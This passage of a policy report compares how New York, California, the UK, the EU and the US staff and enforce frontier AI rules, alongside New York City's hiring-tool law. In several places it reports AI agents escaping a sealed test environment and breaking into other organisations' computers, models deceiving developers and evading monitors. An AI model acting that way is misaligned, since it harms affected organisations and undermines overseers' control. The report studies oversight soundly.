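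The OCC had also changed its view of what counts as a risk. In December 2025, it warned that investing too little in new technology could itself harm a bank's long-term performance, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and directs examiners towards material financial risks (OCC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks*, 2026). The harm from a chatbot that misinforms a few customers a day could easily be too small to count as a material financial risk. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that made supervisory criticism harder, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner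 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

A wish for fewer rules explains why the agencies withdrew so much at once and put nothing binding in its place, but it explains less well why they kept machine learning in scope and singled out generative AI, or why the OCC returned to the subject in November. Technical and political motives were probably both at work. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April change as room for responsible innovation. The American Banker article on unanswered questions sensibly distinguishes removing a framework that does not fit from leaving nothing in its place. The agencies could have removed the framework for technical reasons and left it unreplaced for political ones.

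Legal powers carried over much more easily than methods. ABA Banking Journal reported that, while Martin Gruenberg chaired the FDIC, officials from four agencies said they already had the authority to regulate AI and that banks were responsible even for tools they bought from others. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, made a similar point about the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend throughout the communities they serve. According to American Banker's *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks*, he described examiners who rate banks under that act as "technology agnostic" about why a bank's fair-lending program is weak. These positions apply both to models that produce scores and to models that produce text.

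All these powers, however, apply to the bank, hospital or software company that uses a model. The OCC can examine how a bank supervises its AI assistant, but not the company that trained the model. The OCC's methods were also not designed to test whether that model could help someone build a weapon. New York has nevertheless put its frontier AI office inside its financial regulator.

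## Staffing and placement of the frontier AI offices

New York comes closest to a direct test of whether experience with narrow predictive tools helps a regulator deal with frontier developers. Its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which houses the state's frontier AI office, had already spent years checking how insurers use predictive models. If that experience helps, the benefit should show up there. But DFS also polices cybersecurity and licenses companies, and either could explain a good performance just as well.

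### What the Department of Financial Services already knew

New York created DFS in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. In July 2024, DFS sent insurers a circular letter on using AI and outside consumer data to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Under the letter, an insurer should first check whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should check for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation and, if there is one, look for a less discriminatory method. The measures in the letter include an adverse impact ratio like the one in New York City's hiring audits.

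DFS has also investigated a credit algorithm, after customers complained in November 2019 that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. DFS examined underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. So at least some of its staff have experience analyzing a company's data for discrimination.

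Its cybersecurity experience is more extensive. Under a DFS regulation in force since 2017, banks, insurers and other licensed firms must assess their cyber risks, appoint a chief information security officer, report to DFS on their compliance every year, and notify it of serious incidents within 72 hours. This work already touches on frontier models. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the state told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model could be a reason to update their risk assessments.

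DFS also decides who may do business in the industries it supervises, and charges those firms for the cost of supervision. In 2015, it introduced a license for cryptocurrency businesses, which used a technology unfamiliar to it. In March 2025, it opened a single online portal for dealing with companies and consumers, and its head pointed to three years of investment in staff and technology, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025).

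### What the RAISE Act gives the office to do

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act did not depend on DFS when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a mixed design in which developers would make their unredacted safety protocols available to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and to the attorney general, while a new office inside DFS would monitor compliance and write rules. The final amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, send the developers' reports to the DFS office, now called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). The office reports to the superintendent who runs DFS.

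The act uses California's compute threshold to define a frontier developer. As in California, a large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering topics such as the model's intended uses. It must also report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, and alert a suitable public safety agency within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

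Large developers must also publish, follow and annually review a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must file a disclosure statement every two years, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the statement includes the company's business names and addresses, three points of contact and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more.

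Large developers also pay for the program through a pro rata fee. If DIGIT cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, an equal split would be $1 million each. DFS has long charged banks and insurers similarly, but thousands of firms share those costs. Very few companies train frontier models and earn over $500 million, so each would fund a large share of DIGIT's budget.

The penalties are small for companies this large. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original act.

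Hochul's negotiations also changed the kind of judgment the state has to make. An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Officials enforcing that ban would have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous. The final duties, as Morrison Foerster summarises them, mostly require a company to publish documents, file reports on time, tell the truth in them and keep its own promises, which are the sorts of things financial regulators routinely check.

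### Which older experience fits which task

| Task under the RAISE Act | Closest earlier work at DFS | Kind of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Register developers and their owners, and collect fees | Licensing and charging banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms | Licensing |
| Receive incident reports within 72 hours | Receiving reports of cyberattacks on financial firms | Cybersecurity |
| Keep summaries of internal risks confidential | Handling confidential material from supervised firms | Licensing and supervision |
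| Compare a developer's conduct with its published framework | Checking firms' cybersecurity programs and insurers' controls on their models | Cybersecurity, with some help from predictive models |
| Judge whether a model might help build a weapon or escape control | Nothing close | None |

Work on insurers' predictive models is relevant to only one row of the table, and there it adds little to what cybersecurity staff already know. The statistical skill gained from that work has no obvious use, because the RAISE Act does not address whether a model treats groups equally. The habits that might carry over, such as asking who approved a model and whether anybody tested the vendor's claims, are common to most of DFS's work.

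The 72-hour deadline matches the one in the cybersecurity regulation but probably wasn't copied directly from it. The Future of Privacy Forum found the same deadline in SB 1047, the California bill that inspired the RAISE Act, and in the New York bill before Hochul signed it. Both deadlines may well come from data protection law, which has used 72 hours for years. Even so, DFS is used to receiving reports that quickly, when a company may not yet know what went wrong.

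Technical judgment matters even for incident reports. New York's definition of an incident covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

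Suppose an agent leaves a sealed test environment and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and nobody is hurt. The developer would probably have to report it only if the agent deceived the developer and the test was not designed to elicit deception. To judge whether a developer was right not to report, somebody at DIGIT would need to read the agent's logs and understand how the test worked. Bank examiners and insurance pricing specialists would not normally know how to do this.

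Financial regulation may be more useful for its infrastructure. Narayan argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states could use an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential frontier safety reports securely. Because these reports cover models that companies use only internally, they could contain warnings that other states can't get from public sources. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT share incident reports and risk summaries with other government agencies at its discretion.

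The proposal would save states from building a new system and negotiating access to it. This benefit would come from decades of cooperation between financial licensing authorities and would not depend on DFS's experience with predictive models. The receiving states would still need someone who could interpret the reports.

### New York's first hires

DIGIT's first full-time employee came from outside the department. In September 2026, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Gilman, a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, whose software helps businesses, many in finance, monitor and archive employees' video, voice and chat messages.

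That background suits DIGIT's paperwork well, because a compliance lawyer knows how companies turn a legal duty into internal procedures and which parts they tend to neglect. It is less relevant to testing frontier models, and it does not come from DFS's own work on insurers. Only one appointment has been announced, so it is unclear whether later hires will fill the technical gap or whether experienced DFS staff are helping behind the scenes.

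The office met its first practical deadline when DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, seven weeks after Gilman's appointment. Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). DFS had launched its own portal the year before, so its existing capacity plausibly helped, though online registration is also routine for many agencies that have never supervised banks or algorithms.

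Attorney General Letitia James, whose office will bring the larger cases, announced a second new team on November 17. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, which handles matters such as consumer fraud and antitrust. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots that respond to suicidal users, on features that may harm children, and on intimate images made with AI. It will help investigators elsewhere in the office. The unit was still hiring when James announced it.

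New York has therefore divided the work between a compliance lawyer in a financial regulator and a litigator in a consumer protection office. Both could use experience from older technologies to demand documents and build cases, since that work is largely the same for any product.

Elsewhere, most of the officials who might pass on experience with government AI have few resources, which limits how much they can pass on. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a November survey by the association of state chief information officers, which found that at least 46 states had put somebody in charge of AI initiatives. Of the respondents, 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge.

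### California sends incidents to its emergency office

California's SB 53 places nearly the same duties on the same companies, but requires them to report to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They submit these reports, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, through a secure portal run by the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The public can also use the portal to report incidents.

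In the act's opening findings, the legislature calls prompt reporting essential for public authorities to learn of emerging risks and respond to them (AGORA). An office that already receives warnings at any hour and knows which agency to call is a sensible recipient of these reports. By law, the cybersecurity centre's main mission is to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents that could damage the state's economy, critical infrastructure or computer networks (FindLaw). Serious cyberattacks are among the harms that SB 53 covers.

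The choice also follows advice that lawmakers had received in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a system for reporting harmful events. The report suggested that existing authorities could deal with many of the risks the system uncovered, so new AI-specific powers might not always be necessary. It did not suggest that experience with predictive tools would help, and the emergency office had little of it. However, the office's cybersecurity centre includes staff from the Department of Technology, the military department and the highway patrol, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities*.

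An official who knows whom to warn still has to interpret the incident report. An earthquake or a flood is usually obvious, but an official might read in a summary that a model evaded a monitor in 3 percent of trials and have to decide whether that is an emergency. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. It also calls on the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

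The Office of Emergency Services seems to be filling the gap partly by recruiting from research on frontier AI policy. Michael Chen, who co-wrote that report at the University of Oxford, has since joined the office. One hire doesn't establish whether the office has a full team or a single specialist, but it did not rely only on its emergency managers.

### Who decides what counts as frontier

SB 53 assigns the yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to the Department of Technology, which compiled California's inventory of high-risk systems. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

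The Department of Technology's advisory role was a compromise. Earlier drafts let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but lawmakers replaced this power with the department's annual report, according to a California Assembly analysis. In early 2024, a first version of SB 1047 had gone much further by proposing a Frontier Model Division inside the department, which would have made this older office California's frontier regulator.

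According to the California Department of Technology, the law requires the department to consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple it is to determine whether it applies, and whether outsiders can check that determination.

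These aims conflict. A developer might plan a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and later add 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model months after training began. Excluding the later training would make the model's status clear from the start, but would leave out the kind of training behind many recent gains in ability. Under either rule, only the developer, and perhaps the company that rents it computers, knows how many operations it used.

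Revenue is easier to use because the law goes by the previous calendar year, so a company knows its status before the year begins. But revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, since a company with modest sales and rich investors could train a model as powerful as any of its rivals'.

The department's earlier work may help with one of these questions. Its first inventory listed nothing because agencies applied the definition themselves, and a test that outsiders can apply is meant to prevent that kind of failure. But the legislature wrote the test into SB 53 before the department had drawn its own lessons, since the improved inventory came a year later. The department's recommendations will show whether it learned anything useful.

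The department accepted comments until June 1, 2026. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date. There was no sign of published recommendations by early December 2026.

### California's newer proposals

Governor Newsom has presented California's rules for its own use of AI and its frontier law as one continuous policy. The opening of his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists, in order, a 2023 order on how state agencies use AI, guidelines for buying it and for judging its effects on vulnerable communities, the expert report, and SB 53. The list is accurate, but it doesn't show whether staff moved from one task to the next, and the offices that wrote the buying guidelines don't receive the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

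The order also asked for new proposals, which the state published on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for state-written safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and emergency power to order a shutdown. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the Department of Technology, wrote the proposals after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts.

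One of those experts, Alondra Nelson, had led the White House science office's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 document largely about unfair automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and credit. The 2025 expert report also had some authors with this kind of background. Deborah Raji had audited commercial face analysis software for errors by race and gender, and Sarah Cen had co-written a 2024 paper with Alur on access and evidence in AI auditing. In California, experience with older tools seems to have reached frontier policy mainly through academic advisers, so a comparison of government offices would miss it.

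The advisers' influence is clearest in the emphasis on outside checks. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a way to certify independent organisations that assess AI for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Independent auditing was also the central demand of people who worked on algorithmic bias, though accountants and aircraft inspectors could have suggested it too.

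If the legislature adopts the November proposals, California's officials will need skills that they have hardly used so far. They can easily verify that a company filed a report on time, but to order it to shut down a model, they would have to judge, perhaps within hours, that the danger is real and that a shutdown would work. Inventories and bias audits do not give them practice in making that judgment.

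### Three national bodies

Britain, the European Union and the United States set up specialist bodies for general-purpose models between late 2023 and early 2024. The available headcounts come from different years and cover different kinds of staff, so they give only a rough idea of each body's size.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
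| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission's digital department | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in all in 2025; 36 in the unit that evaluates frontier models in August 2026 | Probably a few dozen |
| Money | About £66 million a year in 2025; £240 million promised in that year's spending review | About €46.5 million to set it up | Up to $10 million in its first budget, for 2024 |
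| Powers over developers | None | Can demand documents and access, and impose fines | None |
| Older work closest to it | A data-ethics unit in the same department | Officials who drafted the AI Act and funded AI research | Testing of face recognition and other biometrics |

#### Britain starts a separate team

Britain had a government body working on narrow tools before it had one for frontier models. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, founded in 2018, published a review in 2020 of bias in algorithms used in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It also helped develop a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. In February 2024, the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

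The government built the new institute from a taskforce on foundation models, not from this unit. It announced the taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and modelled it on the country's Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, an investor from outside government, chaired it and reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its senior hires included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and the government paid some technical staff far more than ordinary civil servants.

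The institute inherited government money, a position close to ministers and help from the security services, but little of the data-ethics unit's work. It has still become one of the most productive public evaluators of frontier models, and regulators elsewhere now use its findings on test awareness and on monitoring AI agents as evidence. So a government can build strong technical capacity for frontier models without drawing much on its experience with risk scores.

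It is unclear whether the experience would have helped. The institute had more money than most comparable bodies and early access to companies' models, and it did not have to enforce anything. With some former bias auditors on staff, it might have done even better, or it might have spent its time on familiar problems.

#### The EU brings policy staff and recruits specialists

The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 inside its digital department, largely by reorganising the staff who already worked on AI. They had funded research and had drafted and negotiated the AI Act, so the office knew the law very well from the start. They had not inspected risk scores or fined a company for misusing one, because the Act's rules on high-risk tools had not come into force.

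The Commission did have specialists in a narrower kind of algorithm. Its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's research service, opened in Seville in April 2023. The centre studies how large platforms recommend and rank content, in support of a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Its methods for getting data from large technology companies could help the AI Office, particularly since some of those companies also develop frontier models.

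The office had to recruit staff to work on frontier models. In 2024 it advertised for technology specialists, offering contracts at Commission pay rates, which AI companies can easily beat. It also invited bids for a contract worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons development. Hiring a contractor is quicker than recruiting specialists, but the office still needs its own staff to judge whether the contractor's tests are good.

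Of the office's 125 staff, 36 have to cover every frontier developer in the EU market. Most of the others work on research funding, innovation, legal compliance and policy. A developer can easily assign more than 36 engineers to a single evaluation, but the Commission doesn't have to repeat that work if it can demand the results and ask good questions about them.

#### The United States puts its centre in a testing agency

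NIST offers the strongest technical link between older and newer work. It has tested face recognition software since 2000. NIST runs developers' software on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen. It then counts false matches between different people and missed matches between photographs of the same person. For a 2019 study of differences between demographic groups, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. For many of the algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for White ones.

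The test works because NIST knows who is in each picture, but open-ended requests to a language model have no such answer key. Even so, keeping the test data secret, running every company's product under the same conditions and publishing the method are also useful for evaluating general-purpose models. Companies already trusted NIST with unreleased software, and it could not punish them, which may have made them more willing to cooperate with its new centre.

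The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST announced in November 2023, combined expertise in narrow tools and frontier AI more clearly than its British counterpart. Its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, brought experience with narrow tools from her work on measuring the quality of fingerprint images. She had also led NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk. Paul Christiano, the institute's first head of AI safety, came from outside NIST. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded a research group whose project on testing dangerous capabilities became METR, an independent evaluator.

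That combination did not last. The institute's director left in February 2025, Tabassi also left the agency that year, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre could still test models, since it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. But a frontier office gains little from an agency's older expertise if the people who have it leave.

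A small budget also limits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to StateScoop, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the Center, ten times the amount in its first budget. Lawmakers had not yet formally introduced the bill, and even if it passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

### How much a staff list proves

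In these cases, older institutions seem to have supplied the new offices with buildings, budgets, legal authority, procedures and contacts, while most of the technical knowledge of frontier models came from companies, universities and independent research groups. DFS's portal and NIST's secure handling of companies' software are examples of the institutional support, while Irving, Christiano and probably Chen brought technical knowledge from outside. This is consistent with some experience carrying over, but outside NIST and the advisers in California, it is hard to find a contribution from work on predictive tools in particular.

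There is little evidence about individual staff because governments announce senior appointments but seldom the rest. DIGIT may have borrowed people who used to examine insurers' algorithms, while an office inside an experienced agency may be staffed entirely by newcomers who never talk to the agency's other staff. This matters because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, as Cohen and Levinthal point out, and newcomers learn it by working with the people who have it.

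Former employees of AI companies know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be, but friends, shares or hopes of another job there may bias them. Moves into AI companies are a problem too. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's emergency office and another has joined Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who advised on the report and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, has moved to OpenAI. These few moves don't establish a trend, but governments and developers are recruiting from the same small group.

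Headcounts indicate how much work an office could attempt, but not how well it does that work. Ten people who know which evaluation to ask for could catch a problem that a hundred people reading summaries would miss. Data on pay, staff turnover and the share of employees who can run an evaluation themselves would also be useful, but few of these offices publish it.

New York and California may soon offer better evidence. From January 2027, the same large developers will have to report to both DIGIT, which sits in a department that has examined predictive models, and California's emergency office, which has not examined them. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. If both offices receive reports of the same incident, comparing their follow-up questions could show whether one understood it better. Some of the difference would come from New York's shorter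 deadline, its fees and its power to write rules, so a single incident would be weak evidence.

Outsiders will have trouble making the comparison because New York and California both keep incident reports confidential. DIGIT's first annual report, due in January 2028, will contain only anonymised information about those reports.

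## Enforcement records: hiring tools in New York City and frontier developers

DIGIT and California's emergency office will have no shared incidents to compare before 2027. New York City has been responsible for enforcing a law on hiring tools since July 2023, so there is already a record to examine. Enforcement against frontier developers began only in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. In both cases, enforcement depends heavily on who decides whether a rule applies.

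### From duty to scope in Local Law 144

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The council gave enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly deals with deceptive sales practices, business licences and workplace rules such as paid sick leave. The department held two rounds of public comment and postponed the law's start twice.

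An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the latest audit on its website, and tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, notes that the employer need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500.

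The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, a tool meets that test under the department's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

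Suppose two firms buy the same screening software. The first gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, the interview 30 percent and references 30 percent, so the law applies because the score has the largest weight. The second gives the interview 40 percent, the score 35 percent and references 25 percent, so the law does not apply unless the firm lets the score overrule the other two. Applicants cannot see either firm's weights, and a firm that never writes its weights down can choose them after somebody asks.

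Language models make the test still easier to avoid, because the rules, like California's inventory law, refer to a "simplified output". An employer that has a model write a paragraph about each applicant may fall outside the rules, even if the recruiter relies on the paragraph as heavily as they would on a score.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, researchers had 155 Cornell University students look for signs that employers were obeying the law. Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

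That is 5 percent, but it isn't a compliance rate, because the number of employers using a covered tool is unknown. If all 267 used one, 253 had apparently broken the law, and if only those 14 did, compliance was perfect. An employer that posts nothing may have no tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing posted cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

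When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another had published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published fell below 0.8, the usual benchmark. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it. Some had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

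Those clients had a reason not to publish a low ratio. The city doesn't penalise one, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence of discrimination, so a company might well prefer to risk a city fine. The study cannot prove that employers hid bad results, and it covered mainly employers that recruit Cornell students, only months after the law took effect. Even so, by November 2024 only 116 audits were publicly known across the city.

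### The state audits the enforcer

In December 2025, State Comptroller DiNapoli's office published a critical audit of how the department had enforced the law in its first two years. Because the department relied on complaints, the auditors tested whether complaints got through by calling 311, the city's general helpline, to raise problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

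A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that there were 12 test calls and that the department received two complaints in two years. If 12 is right, the 75 percent is a rough estimate, and the true share of lost calls could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. Even at the low end, the helpline would lose about two in five complaints.

The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. City staff had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted their results. One company can account for several violations, and the city has not fully investigated the 17, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the companies broke the law. But both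 teams judged the same companies against the same law, so the gap is strong evidence that the city had not looked closely.

The department had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but its reviewers used neither when they judged the 32 companies. They had also taken the names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review left out any employer that used a covered tool but had not published an audit.

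*Null Compliance* states that the department has no power to investigate without a complaint. The state auditors concluded that it has this power but rarely uses it. The auditors are probably right, because the department defended its reliance on complaints by citing a shortage of resources.

In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also reported that there had not been many complaints. That was weak evidence of good behavior, since rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part, and the helpline would probably have misdirected the few who did.

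One cursory review of 32 companies gave the department very little practice that could help it, or anyone else, with frontier models.

The department accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of technical advisers and closer reading of bias audits. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

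### A new commissioner in 2026

Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration, has since become the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for investigations that depend on data. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing models and customer-service chatbots before the department contacts them.

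The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a speech in which Levine set out a strategy of enforcing existing laws and making the city better able to challenge technology companies. The New York City Council is still gathering information, and its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees.

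The department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026, and much of its publicised work concerns prices and subscriptions. Its enforcement results over the next year or two should help explain the earlier failure. If better-funded staff find many violations under the unchanged law, the main problem was money and priorities, but if they still find almost none, the wording of the law is the likelier cause.

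### Do the frontier laws have the same weakness?

Local Law 144 lets the regulated company decide whether it is covered, and a company that wrongly decides it isn't looks just like one that has no tool. California's and New York's frontier laws also depend heavily on what developers say about themselves. They share the weakness in some places and avoid it in others:

| | Hiring tools in New York City | Frontier developers |
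|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether the law applies | The employer, from how it weighs the tool's output | The developer, from its training compute and revenue |
| Easiest way out | Give one other factor more weight | Train a smaller model or earn less |
| What outsiders see when a company publishes nothing | The same as if it had no tool | A famous model with no safety framework |
| Who writes the content of the duty | The city, which fixes the calculation | Largely the developer |
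| Who is likely to learn of a violation first | The employer or its auditor | The developer, or a company its model has harmed |

The thresholds are the stronger part of the frontier laws. An employer can easily escape Local Law 144 by changing a number in its hiring procedure, but a leading developer could escape the frontier laws only by giving up the scale that makes it a leader. Outsiders can also roughly estimate a model's training compute from its performance and the developer's data centers, so the largest companies could not plausibly deny that they are covered. A smaller company near a threshold could plausibly deny it, and a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise.

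The EU guards more directly against companies failing to report. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. New York State's register of large developers should also help, by making it easy to spot a developer that is missing. New York City never built a public register of bias audits, so anyone checking compliance has to search employers' websites one by one.

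The safety frameworks are weaker. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen until two outside teams have tested its safeguards, while another promises "proportionate safeguards". A regulator could show that the first had broken its promise, but would struggle to show the same of the second. California and New York penalise large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer has reason to recommend vague ones. Employers face much the same incentive, since an honest and detailed bias audit can be used against them. Publishing the frameworks creates some pressure the other way, because customers, journalists and employees can compare them.

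Incident reports depend almost as much on the company. If a developer reports nothing, it may have had no incident, failed to notice one, judged one too minor to report, or hidden one. But the frontier laws have checks that Local Law 144 lacks. California protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and it lets the public use its reporting portal. When a model breaks into another company's computers, that company may also have security staff who can detect the intrusion, while a rejected job applicant has no comparable help.

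The Comptroller's auditors used a method that would work well here. They could submit test incidents to California's and New York's portals, by agreement with the offices, and record how long a competent official takes to read them. They could also have a second team review the same safety frameworks that state staff have reviewed and compare the two lists of problems. Neither check requires advanced knowledge of AI unless the teams disagree about a technical point.

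### California turns to older law

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued the company on November 16.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the result a "public nuisance", a legal category for conduct that harms or endangers the community at large, and argues that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports the further claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices in question.

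OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta could make both the nuisance and deception arguments without SB 53, California's frontier act. The state's nuisance provisions date from its Civil Code of 1872, and the ban on deceiving customers applies to any business. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt, while a nuisance claim does not depend on that definition, on a compute threshold or on the wording of the company's framework. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI, whereas a judge who finds a nuisance can order a company to stop it.

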